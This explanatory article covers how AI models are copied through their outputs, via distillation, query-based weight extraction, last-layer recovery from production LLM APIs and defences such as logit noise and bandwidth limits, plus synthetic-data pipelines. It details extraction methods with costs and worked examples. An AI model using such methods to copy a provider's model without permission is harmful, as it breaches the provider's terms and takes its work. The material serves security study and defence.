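# Copying trained AI models through their outputs: distillation, synthetic data and the limits of weight secrecy

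## Weights, outputs and distillation

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies use it to make small, cheap models from large, expensive ones. Outsiders can use it too. Even if a company keeps the file containing its model in a guarded data centre and only sells answers to customers' questions, a customer who collects enough answers can train a model on them.

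The guarded file holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model outputs for any input. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write, it uses the weights and the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The program then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers often work with the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities, because adding logarithms is easier than multiplying many very small numbers.

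Training begins with a very large collection of text. The training program runs the model over a passage, measures how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. These adjustments aim to lower the loss, which is the measure of the model's error. Two further kinds of training turn the result into a product. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example prompts paired with the responses it wants, and the program repeats the same procedure on these pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a test or a judge scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

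Customers' programs use the finished model through an application programming interface (API), sending a prompt to the developer's servers and receiving text in return. Some APIs also return log-probabilities or the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer. Weight secrecy means selling access to a model in this way while keeping the weights on the developer's servers.

### What there is to copy

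A 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues explains why developers should protect a model's weights ahead of their other assets. The weights combine the results of all the data, research and computing that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs little more. The report estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief might be able to infer the architecture (the network's design) from the structure of the weights. The other assets are also harder to secure. An engineer can memorise an architecture and take it elsewhere, and much training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

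For a 2024 RAND report, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists in security and AI and sorted attackers into five classes. From least to most capable, these are amateurs; professional hackers; criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees; routine operations by state hacking groups; and priority operations by the most capable states. They matched each class with a security level that should stop it. They judged the highest level unattainable for the time being and saw no feasible way to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

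Most of the 38 methods of stealing weights in RAND's report are forms of burglary or espionage, such as stealing passwords, bribing staff or tampering with hardware. Two others, model extraction and distillation, work by querying the model. Model extraction infers some or all of the weights from the answers to many queries, and experts' views of its practicality ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Distillation reproduces what the model does without recovering its weights. RAND treats these as independent paths, so closing every other route does nothing to stop them. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which gives a developer some chance of noticing a copy on its way out, but that protection doesn't apply to answers, which are small and which the developer sends out on purpose.

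A rival may want a model's weights, its behaviour or its training data. A rival with the weights has the model itself, and can retrain it, resell it and run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. A rival that has copied the behaviour has a different network with its own weights, often smaller and of a different design, that responds to prompts much as the original does. The rival can run, alter and sell this network just as freely, but only tests can establish how closely it matches the original, and on which prompts. The training data alone do not provide a model, because the rival would still need the computing power and the training methods. But the data may include private or copyrighted text, so they also interest people who don't want to build a model.

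Distillation is possible because a network's behaviour can be copied without its weights. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed that researchers tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how that knowledge could pass to a network of a different shape. They suggested thinking of the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A second network can learn this mapping from examples, as Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown by compressing groups of models into single small ones.

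### Soft targets

The examples that Hinton and colleagues used were the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. An image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a very small chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and ratios like this carry a lot of information about how the classifier generalises. The bare label "BMW" carries none of it. Unfortunately the probabilities in question are often so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. The remedy is to divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With teacher logits vᵢ and student logits zᵢ, the two softened distributions are

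pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)  and  qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one flattens them. The distillation loss is

L = T² · KL(p‖q) = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when teacher and student agree, and large when the student gives little probability to something that the teacher finds likely. (The 2015 paper uses the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. The two differ by a quantity that depends only on the teacher, so the same student minimises both.) The factor T² is there because the gradients, the nudges that training applies, shrink roughly as 1/T² when the temperature rises. If the correct answers are known, the developer adds the ordinary loss on those answers, usually with a much lower weight.

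Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher's logits are 6 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 0 for "carrot". The student's are 6, 0 and 3, so it has the right answer but the wrong runner-up.

| Token | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
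| Sydney | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| carrot | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

The student's loss on the label "Canberra" is −log 0.950, or 0.051. The teacher's loss would be the same, so only the divergence distinguishes the two models. At T = 3 the "Canberra" term is zero, because the two probabilities are equal. The logarithm of the ratio is 1 for "Sydney" and −1 for "carrot", which gives 0.245 − 0.090 = 0.155, and multiplying by T² = 9 gives a loss of 1.39. At T = 1 the loss is only 0.135. The upward push on the student's "Sydney" logit is T(p − q), which is 0.46 at T = 3 and 0.045 at T = 1, so softening makes the correction about ten times as strong.

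The student's developer needs the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, or at least for the most likely tokens at each step, to compute this loss. The loss also compares the two models token by token, so its basic form requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

### Training on the teacher's text

A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so a wrong word early in a sentence can spoil the rest. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) worked on machine translation. They tried training the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each word, but they wanted it to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to entire sentences. That loss is a sum over every possible sentence, which is far too many to compute. So they replaced the teacher's distribution with the single most probable sentence that a search procedure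 could find. The loss then becomes −log p(ŷ | s), the negative log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's translation ŷ of the source sentence s.

This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's translation in place of a human one. The procedure is to train a teacher, have it translate the training sentences, and train the student on those translations. This approximation worked well in practice, even though the chosen sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability in translation between German and English, and 2.3% between Thai and English. Kim and Rush also pointed to the alternative of drawing sentences at random from the teacher.

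An API customer receives roughly random draws from the teacher. Averaged over enough draws, the student's loss approaches the full sum over all sentences, so text alone can eventually provide the same information as the probabilities, but this takes many samples. A customer who asked the teacher described above the Australian question a thousand times, at the ordinary temperature, would see "Sydney" about 47 times and "carrot" two or three times, enough for only a rough estimate of the ratio between them. A single request that returned log-probabilities would supply that ratio.

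*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes this text-only form of distillation as typical for large language models. The student's developer collects prompts, gathers the teacher's responses and runs supervised fine-tuning on the pairs. Reasoning traces are especially useful where the API shows them, because they give the student the steps of a solution as well as its result. This process does not require log-probabilities or a shared vocabulary.

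### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student trained only on the teacher's text has to continue its own text when it is used, so one early mistake can lead it into contexts that the teacher's examples never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice seldom reaches.

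Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, address this by letting the student write first. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing its next step, and "on-policy" training uses the model's own output.) The student answers a prompt. At every token of that answer the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far, and the loss is the average divergence between the two models over the answer y, which has N tokens:

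L = (1/N) · Σₙ KL( teacher(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ student(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ).

Here x is the prompt. Training then adjusts the student, the student generates new answers, and the cycle repeats, so the text it trains on improves as the student does.

The order of the two models inside the divergence matters. As written, the loss pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might produce. A much smaller model may be unable to do this without also producing text that the teacher would almost never generate. Reversing the order concentrates the student on the teacher's likely outputs but makes its text somewhat less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the task. LMSYS (2026) has added the reversed version to its training software and offers a mode in which the teacher scores only the token that the student wrote at each position. These scores work much like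 the rewards of reinforcement learning, and developers can add the two together. They are more informative than a single score for a whole attempt because they indicate where the student went wrong. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe on-policy distillation or something close to it.

In its standard form, the method requires giving the teacher an answer that the student wrote and reading off the probability the teacher assigns to each token. *SODA* (2026) therefore rules out the standard methods for anyone who can only get text from a commercial API. Researchers have devised substitutes. In the setting that *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies, the teacher writes answers to a prompt, and these are used to give feedback on the student's own attempts at the same prompt. A teacher can also score attempts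 against a list of criteria, and the score then serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude in this way.

### What customers can do, and what they may do

A customer who receives only text can fine-tune a student on it and ask the teacher to grade the student's work, but cannot use soft targets or token-by-token scoring, which require log-probabilities. APIs widely offered log-probabilities in earlier years, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, as Libon and colleagues recount. OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced the full reasoning traces of some models with summaries. These restrictions reduce the information available to a student, but they don't prevent distillation from text, because providers must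 return answers to customers.

Distillation can work whether or not the customer has permission. Anthropic describes it as "a widely used and legitimate training method" and reports that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Its objection to the campaigns it attributes to DeepSeek and two other companies is that they used fraudulent accounts to break its terms of service and regional restrictions. "Unauthorised distillation" means distillation that breaches a provider's terms. Providers also call it a distillation attack, or adversarial or illicit distillation, but the training procedure can be the same one that the provider runs on its own models. If anything, the provider has an advantage, because it holds the weights and can therefore compute every logit and score any text that a student model writes.

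## What a model's outputs reveal about its weights

For the simplest kinds of model, a company that sells answers also gives away the weights. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, is one of these. The model takes d numbers that describe a case, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant β, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

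An outsider can reverse σ by computing log(p/(1 − p)), which is the sum that went into it. Each probability the model returns therefore gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

Take d = 2, and suppose a lender scores applicants by income and debt, both on a standard scale. The secret weights are 2 for income and −1 for debt, and the constant is 0.5. A customer sends three applications:

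| Income, debt | Probability returned | log(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

The first row gives the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals wouldn't help the lender much, since the customer would still get 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would help more, because the customer would then need many more queries to find the boundary between approvals and refusals.

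In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on standard datasets. The copies took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and they agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the prices Google then charged for predictions, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so copying a model trained at great expense on millions of records takes no more queries than copying one trained on a hundred. For the more complex models they tested, withholding the probabilities raised the number of queries up to a hundredfold, but they still obtained close copies.

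Researchers copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights. The equations linking its weights to its outputs can't be solved directly, so they trained a second network to reproduce the probabilities it returned, which is a form of distillation. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. Such training can produce weights that fit the outputs well but differ from the original weights.

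### Exact recovery of small networks

A neural network computes weighted sums in successive layers and applies a simple non-linear function between layers. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, where one unit of the network switches on or off. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues used the creases to work out the weights of networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output).

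Suppose one unit contributes 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1) to the output. At its crease the slope changes by 6 in the x₁ direction and by 3 in the x₂ direction, so the first weight is twice the size of the second. When both inputs rise at the same rate, the slope changes by 3. It would change by 9 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs must differ. The attacker repeats these measurements for every unit, tests which side of its crease each unit is active on, and solves linear equations for the final layer. The measurements can't separate the factor 3 from the weights 2 and −1, because 6 · max(0, x₁ − x₂/2 + 1/2) gives the same output for every input, but either version works equally well in a copy.

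On networks that read handwritten digits, the method needed about 150,000 queries to recover 12,500 weights, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. For 100,000 weights it needed about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the original on two images. Deeper networks are harder to copy, because an attacker controls the inputs of later layers only indirectly and small errors in the first layer grow in the next. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that recovers one layer at a time with much greater precision. It extracted a digit network of 100,000 weights in under an hour, with about three million queries, and the copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003. The deeper networks it extracted had at most about 4,000 weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic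 Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) presents a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and applies it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights.

These attacks read the network's numerical outputs, and later researchers have tried to recover weights without them. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes recovering a network of 100,000 weights from its output labels alone, in several hours on one processor core. Deeper networks are still harder to copy. Those in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) had four or six hidden layers but only 16 units in each, and the copies agreed with them on more than 98% of random inputs. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural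 Networks* (2025) extends exact recovery to networks that use a variant of the ReLU and leaves more complex designs as an open question. The experiments in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) gave the attacker access to the network's internal signals and even its weights, but the copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of images.

A model with a trillion weights is more than 800,000 times as large as the biggest network in this line of work. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several obstacles besides size. The attacks measure slopes by changing an input very slightly, which is possible with the brightness of a pixel but not with text, because a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models mostly use activation functions other than the ReLU. They also contain components that the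 attacks cannot handle, such as the attention mechanism, which combines information from different places in a text. Finally, the attacks need very precise outputs, but language model APIs round the numbers they return.

Some networks would be infeasible to copy even if their outputs were exact. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network can be built to return zero for all but a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. An outsider has to find those inputs by guessing, and the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the network's width.

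### The last layer of production models

A language model's outputs can still reveal the weights of one layer. The model's last step multiplies a hidden vector h, the network's summary of the text so far, by a matrix W to produce the logits, z = Wh. The vector h has H entries, where H is the hidden width, and z has one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. V is usually much larger than H. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths of several thousand.

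Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the hidden width is two. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), which the customer can't see. The customer sees these logits:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

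Column C equals column B minus column A. Any further prompt will also give a combination of A and B, because two hidden numbers determine all four logits. The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a combination of the others. This matrix has rank 2, and would still have rank 2 after a thousand prompts. In general, the stacked logits form the product of W and a matrix of hidden vectors, so their rank cannot exceed H, and it equals H once the prompts are varied enough. A customer can therefore find the hidden width by collecting logits until new columns no longer raise the rank.

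Together, columns A and B of the same table also give the customer W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. Nobody can find that matrix from the logits alone, because a model with the altered W, and hidden vectors changed to compensate, would return the same logits.

Real outputs contain rounding errors, which make each column appear slightly independent of the others. Researchers therefore compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction, and estimate the width from the point where these values drop sharply. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models whose widths are public. The estimate was within one of the published width for five of them, including a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights and a width of 8,192. For the smallest GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of the official 768, and they found that the model's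 hidden vectors occupy only 757 dimensions.

Commercial APIs returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, rather than all the logits. Some also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to prevent a word from appearing. Customers could combine these features to work out the missing logits relative to one another. A bias can bring any token into the visible list, and subtracting the known bias from the difference between two log-probabilities in the same response gives the difference between the original logits. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested this method on five of its models.

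| OpenAI model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

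Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In nearly 6,000 outputs, the singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because designers usually choose powers of two, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a width of 4,096 and suggested that faulty outputs had inflated the measurement. They added that known models of this width have around 7 billion weights. Applying that size to gpt-3.5-turbo is a further guess, because the width itself was guessed from convention. The total could be much higher if the model activated only some of its weights for each token, as many do.

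They also noticed that knowing some columns reduces the number of API calls needed to get more. In the toy example, a customer who knows columns A and B and sees that a new prompt gives tokens 1 and 2 the logits 4 and 3 can work out that the new column is A + B, so the other two logits are 7 and 5. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this shortcut reduces the API calls needed for a full set of logits from about 20,000 to about 800, which would help anyone who wants soft targets for distillation.

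The stolen layer has little commercial value. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or 131 million, which is about 2% of the model's weights. In the 65-billion version the share is 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to reach the one beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), an independent researcher's study of toy models, suggests a reason. In one toy network, 87.5% of the weights in an inner matrix could change without affecting any output, because they acted only on directions that no input used. Two inner layers of different widths also produced identical outputs. If large models behave the same way, no amount of querying could determine their inner weights, though Khilar doesn't prove this.

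### Restricting and perturbing the scores

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before they published, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. An API could forbid a bias and log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Withholding log-probabilities altogether doesn't stop the attack if the bias remains, because a customer can raise a token's score until the model picks it and deduce the logit from the bias this took. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available. Removing the bias feature would work, according to Finlayson and colleagues, but customers use it to control what a model writes.

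By 2026 the major models no longer accepted the queries the original attack relied on, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* They tried to disguise the rank by adding noise to the logits, so that a provider could return scores without revealing the model's hidden width. Adding the same noise to every response fails because subtracting one response from another removes it. Fresh random noise works at first, but a customer can send each prompt repeatedly and average the answers, and in their tests this defence started to fail at about 40 repeats. Multiplying the logits by random factors damaged the model's text and still left the rank visible. They also tried sorting the noise so that the likeliest token received the largest boost, which keeps the tokens in order. On the open model Mistral-7B, the sorted noise alone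 revealed the hidden width, because the order of the logits carries the same structure as the logits themselves.

Their own method generates the noise from the hidden vector with a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an attacker can't remove it by repeating the prompt and averaging the results, while different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Before adding the noise, the provider applies an order-preserving function to the logits, which makes the noise less likely to change the model's choice of token. Boyle and colleagues report that the Gaussian version withstood every attack they considered and kept the quality of the text high. That is encouraging, but attacks they didn't consider might still work.

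In *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the provider instead uses noise to make a student trained on its scores worse, and adds it only to the scores sent to suspicious accounts. The provider chooses how much accuracy the scores should lose, and a formula fitted to the model gives the amount of noise. Averaging M answers to the same prompt divides the variance of the noise by M, so reducing the variance to a tenth takes ten times as many queries. Wang and colleagues prove that no other calculation does better in the worst case, but their proof covers only the recovery of the scores for a single prompt. A distiller trains on many prompts, and the training itself averages out some of the noise. *Caliber* leaves open how many queries a whole distillation would need.

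All these defences apply to numerical scores. If an API returns only text, a provider that wants to hinder a distiller has to alter the text.

### Many weights, similar behaviour

Distillation avoids the obstacles to exact recovery because it doesn't require finding the original weights. Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Reordering the 256 units in one layer of a simple network doesn't change its outputs if the connections move with them, and there are more than 10⁵⁰⁶ possible orders. Rescaling, as in the ReLU example, gives infinitely many more equivalent sets. Even more networks behave almost identically, and any of them would satisfy someone who wants to use or sell the model.

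How close a copy has to be depends on what it is for. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, which means getting the right answers, from fidelity, which means giving the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. A competitor mostly wants accuracy. Fidelity matters to someone who wants to study the copy to attack the original, for example by finding inputs that fool both. Fidelity is also much harder to achieve by training. In one experiment, the researchers gave the attacker the original image classifier's own training data. The copy still agreed with the original on only 93.4% of test images, because random choices during training led the two networks to make different mistakes. The original was right on about 90% of the images, so a copy could disagree with it fairly often and still be just as accurate.

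A company that distils a large language model also normally starts with a student that has already learned grammar, facts and programming languages from a huge collection of text. The teacher's answers only have to show the student how to use what it knows and fill some of the gaps. Prior knowledge doesn't help with exact recovery, because each unknown weight needs its own measurements. Jagielski and colleagues used 140,000 queries to train a copy of a classifier that had learned from a billion private images. They needed about as many for exact recovery of their smallest digit network, which had 12,500 weights.

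### Bandwidth limits

Some developers try to protect the weights by limiting how fast data can leave their systems, as Anthropic did in the ASL-3 security measures it introduced in 2025. These limits rely on the weight file being large. The rough calculation below shows what they protect. Its sizes are illustrative assumptions, except for the 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic reported for campaigns against its model Claude.

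| Data | Assumptions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte |
| Answers in 16 million exchanges | 1,000 tokens per answer, 4 bytes per token | 64 gigabytes |
| Pretraining corpus | 15 trillion tokens, 4 bytes per token | 60 terabytes |

On these figures, the answers take up about a sixteenth as much space as the weight file. If a developer stored each weight in half a byte and each answer included a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, the file would shrink to 500 gigabytes and the answers would grow to 640, so either could be larger. The corpus is by far the largest of the three under both sets of assumptions. Most of the information in the student model comes from the corpus, and a distiller can collect a similar one from the public internet or start from a model that someone else has trained and released.

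Suppose a developer limits the data leaving the machines that store the weights to one megabyte per second, not counting answers to customers. Copying the file would take more than eleven days, during which security staff could notice the transfer and stop it. The limit would not affect a distiller, because it exempts answers to customers. If the 16 million answers went out over 100 days, they would average about 7 kilobytes per second. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that the campaigns used about 24,000 accounts. That is roughly 670 answers per account, or 2.7 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo.

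A provider couldn't tighten the limit enough to catch this without also restricting the answers it sells. If it sent customers 250 million answers of this length a day, they would total a terabyte, as much as the entire weight file. To stop a distiller, it would have to recognise which customers are collecting training data, and the volume of traffic is little help in identifying them.

### What only the weights provide

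Someone who steals the weights file has a model of the original quality as soon as they have the hardware to run it. A distiller has to pay for the answers, supply a base model and train it, and the result may still be worse than the original. The stolen copy also behaves like the original in situations that nobody has tried. If the original responds in a special way to a rare phrase, the stolen copy does too, but a distilled model probably won't unless the phrase, or something like it, appeared in the distiller's prompts.

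The thief can also compute any quantity inside the network, including the full logits for any text and the gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would alter the output. With the logits, a thief who wants a smaller model can use every form of distillation that the original developer can. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out that gradients make it easier to find inputs that evade a spam or abuse filter, and that full access helps an attacker extract sensitive training data, such as credit card numbers in a language model's training text.

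A close enough copy can sometimes provide part of this advantage. Tramèr and colleagues worked with a simple classifier that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier method could reconstruct a recognisable picture of each person by querying the classifier, but it took about 800,000 queries for all 40. They used 41,216 queries to train a copy, then ran the reconstruction on the copy without querying the original again. The faces looked the same as those obtained from the original weights. The copy had the same simple design as the original and matched its probabilities very closely. A distilled language model usually has a different design from the original and was pretrained on other data, so much of what an attacker finds inside it will concern its own training.

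## How developers report making training data with models

Developers describe much of their distillation as producing synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written, selected or graded. That model may be an earlier version of the student, a larger model from the same company, or another company's model accessed through an API. The steps are much the same in each case, so companies' accounts of their own work also show what an outsider could do with answers bought from another company's model.

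### One item through the pipeline

*Inkling*, Thinking Machines Lab's July 2026 announcement of its first model, describes how the company asked the model, also called Inkling, to fine-tune itself to answer without the letter e. The model wrote a script to generate answers, score them and train on the results, and the whole run took about 27 minutes. The example below uses the script's scoring rule with invented prompts and answers.

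A pipeline usually starts with seed prompts, which people write or collect from real use. Suppose one seed is "Suggest a healthy breakfast." A model reads several seeds and writes similar prompts, including "Suggest a filling breakfast for a long hike." It then answers the new prompt several times, instructed to avoid the letter e.

| Answer | Score from the letter test | Verdict of a second model |
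|---|---|---|
| Porridge with nuts and honey. | 0 | not needed |
| Rocks, sand and a cup of mud. | 10 | reject |
| Pack nuts, a banana and a ham roll. | 10 | accept |

Inkling's script gave an answer 10 points if it had no letter e and 0 otherwise, with a passing mark of 10. This test rejects the porridge answer but passes the rocks answer, because it checks only spelling. Developers often use a second model to judge qualities that a simple program can't measure.

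The next step removes near-duplicates, which waste computing and encourage the student to memorise particular wordings. *Self-Instruct* (2022), an early paper on generating instructions with a model, describes a filter based on shared words. It takes the longest series of words that two prompts contain in the same order, doubles its length and divides by the total number of words in both. The hiking prompt shares "suggest a breakfast" with the seed, which gives 2 × 3/(4 + 8) = 0.5. "Suggest a quick healthy breakfast" would score 2 × 4/(4 + 5) = 0.89. The paper's limit is 0.7, so the filter would keep the hiking prompt and remove the other one. Running the filter before generating answers avoids answering duplicates.

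The developer then uses the hiking prompt and the ham roll answer for supervised fine-tuning. The developer can leave out the instruction about the letter e so that the student learns to write this way without being told to. In reinforcement learning, the scores would instead serve as rewards for the student's own answers. If the letter test were the only reward, training would reinforce the answer about rocks as strongly as the one about the ham roll.

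### Instructions and textbooks

The *Self-Instruct* method started with 175 tasks written by people. OpenAI's GPT-3, a plain pretrained model, generated about 52,000 more instructions, and the researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the filtered results. GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so nothing passed from one company's model to another's. Stanford's Alpaca soon used the same method with an OpenAI model as the teacher and a Meta model as the student, which made it distillation.

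Other developers tried to get more variety or to rely less on text written by models. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the model proposes topics, a filter removes repeats, and the model then writes instructions about the remaining topics. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with text that people had published on the web. Their model wrote an instruction that each text could answer and selected the best pairs, so the student learned from synthetic instructions and human-written answers.

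Microsoft used synthetic data to pretrain its Phi models. For phi-1, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and a smaller set of exercises with solutions. Because a model given the same request repeatedly produces similar text, they varied the topics and intended readers. They also had GPT-4 grade a sample of existing code for its educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and used it to select about six billion tokens. People had therefore written most of phi-1's training text, but GPT-4's grades guided its selection. The model had only 1.3 billion weights and solved about half of a standard set of Python problems. For phi-4, in 2024, Microsoft reported a pretraining mix that included 40% synthetic text and 15% rewritten web pages.

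### Mathematics and code

Checking is easiest where a program can decide whether an answer is right. For its reasoning model R1 (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared final answers in mathematics with known solutions and ran generated code against tests. It first used the results as rewards in reinforcement learning. Then it had the trained model write many solutions, kept the correct ones and used them for fine-tuning, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. (DeepSeek also used these examples to train smaller students.)

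Discarding failures lets a mediocre model produce a good dataset. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But a solution can reach the right number through two errors that cancel out, and code can pass every test and still fail on an untested case. For some coding tasks, Thinking Machines Lab therefore added a grader that evaluated the model's approach as well as whether its code passed (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

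### Agents and simulated tools

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reading what they return. Its training data has to cover the full record of calls, results and decisions, called a trajectory. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, trajectories are harder to generate than single question-and-answer pairs, and developers have trouble controlling how difficult the tasks are.

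The Chinese company Moonshot AI described a large pipeline of this kind in its 2025 report on Kimi K2. It collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 others. Models then wrote tasks, each with a list of success criteria, and played the users, while a simulator returned the tools' results. A judge model compared each trajectory with the criteria, and Moonshot kept only those that passed. For coding tasks, it also ran real programs. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a successor model that can split a task into parts and run several agents on them at once, so a full record of its work would also include decisions about how to divide the task.

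*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a separate family of open models, explains how to keep generated tasks solvable. The pipeline starts from the name of a domain, such as flight booking, and builds a graph that links two tools when one needs something the other provides. For example, a search tool might return a flight number that the booking tool requires, and a cancellation tool might work only after a booking exists. Each task is a path through this graph, so it can't require a tool that doesn't exist or information that no earlier step supplies.

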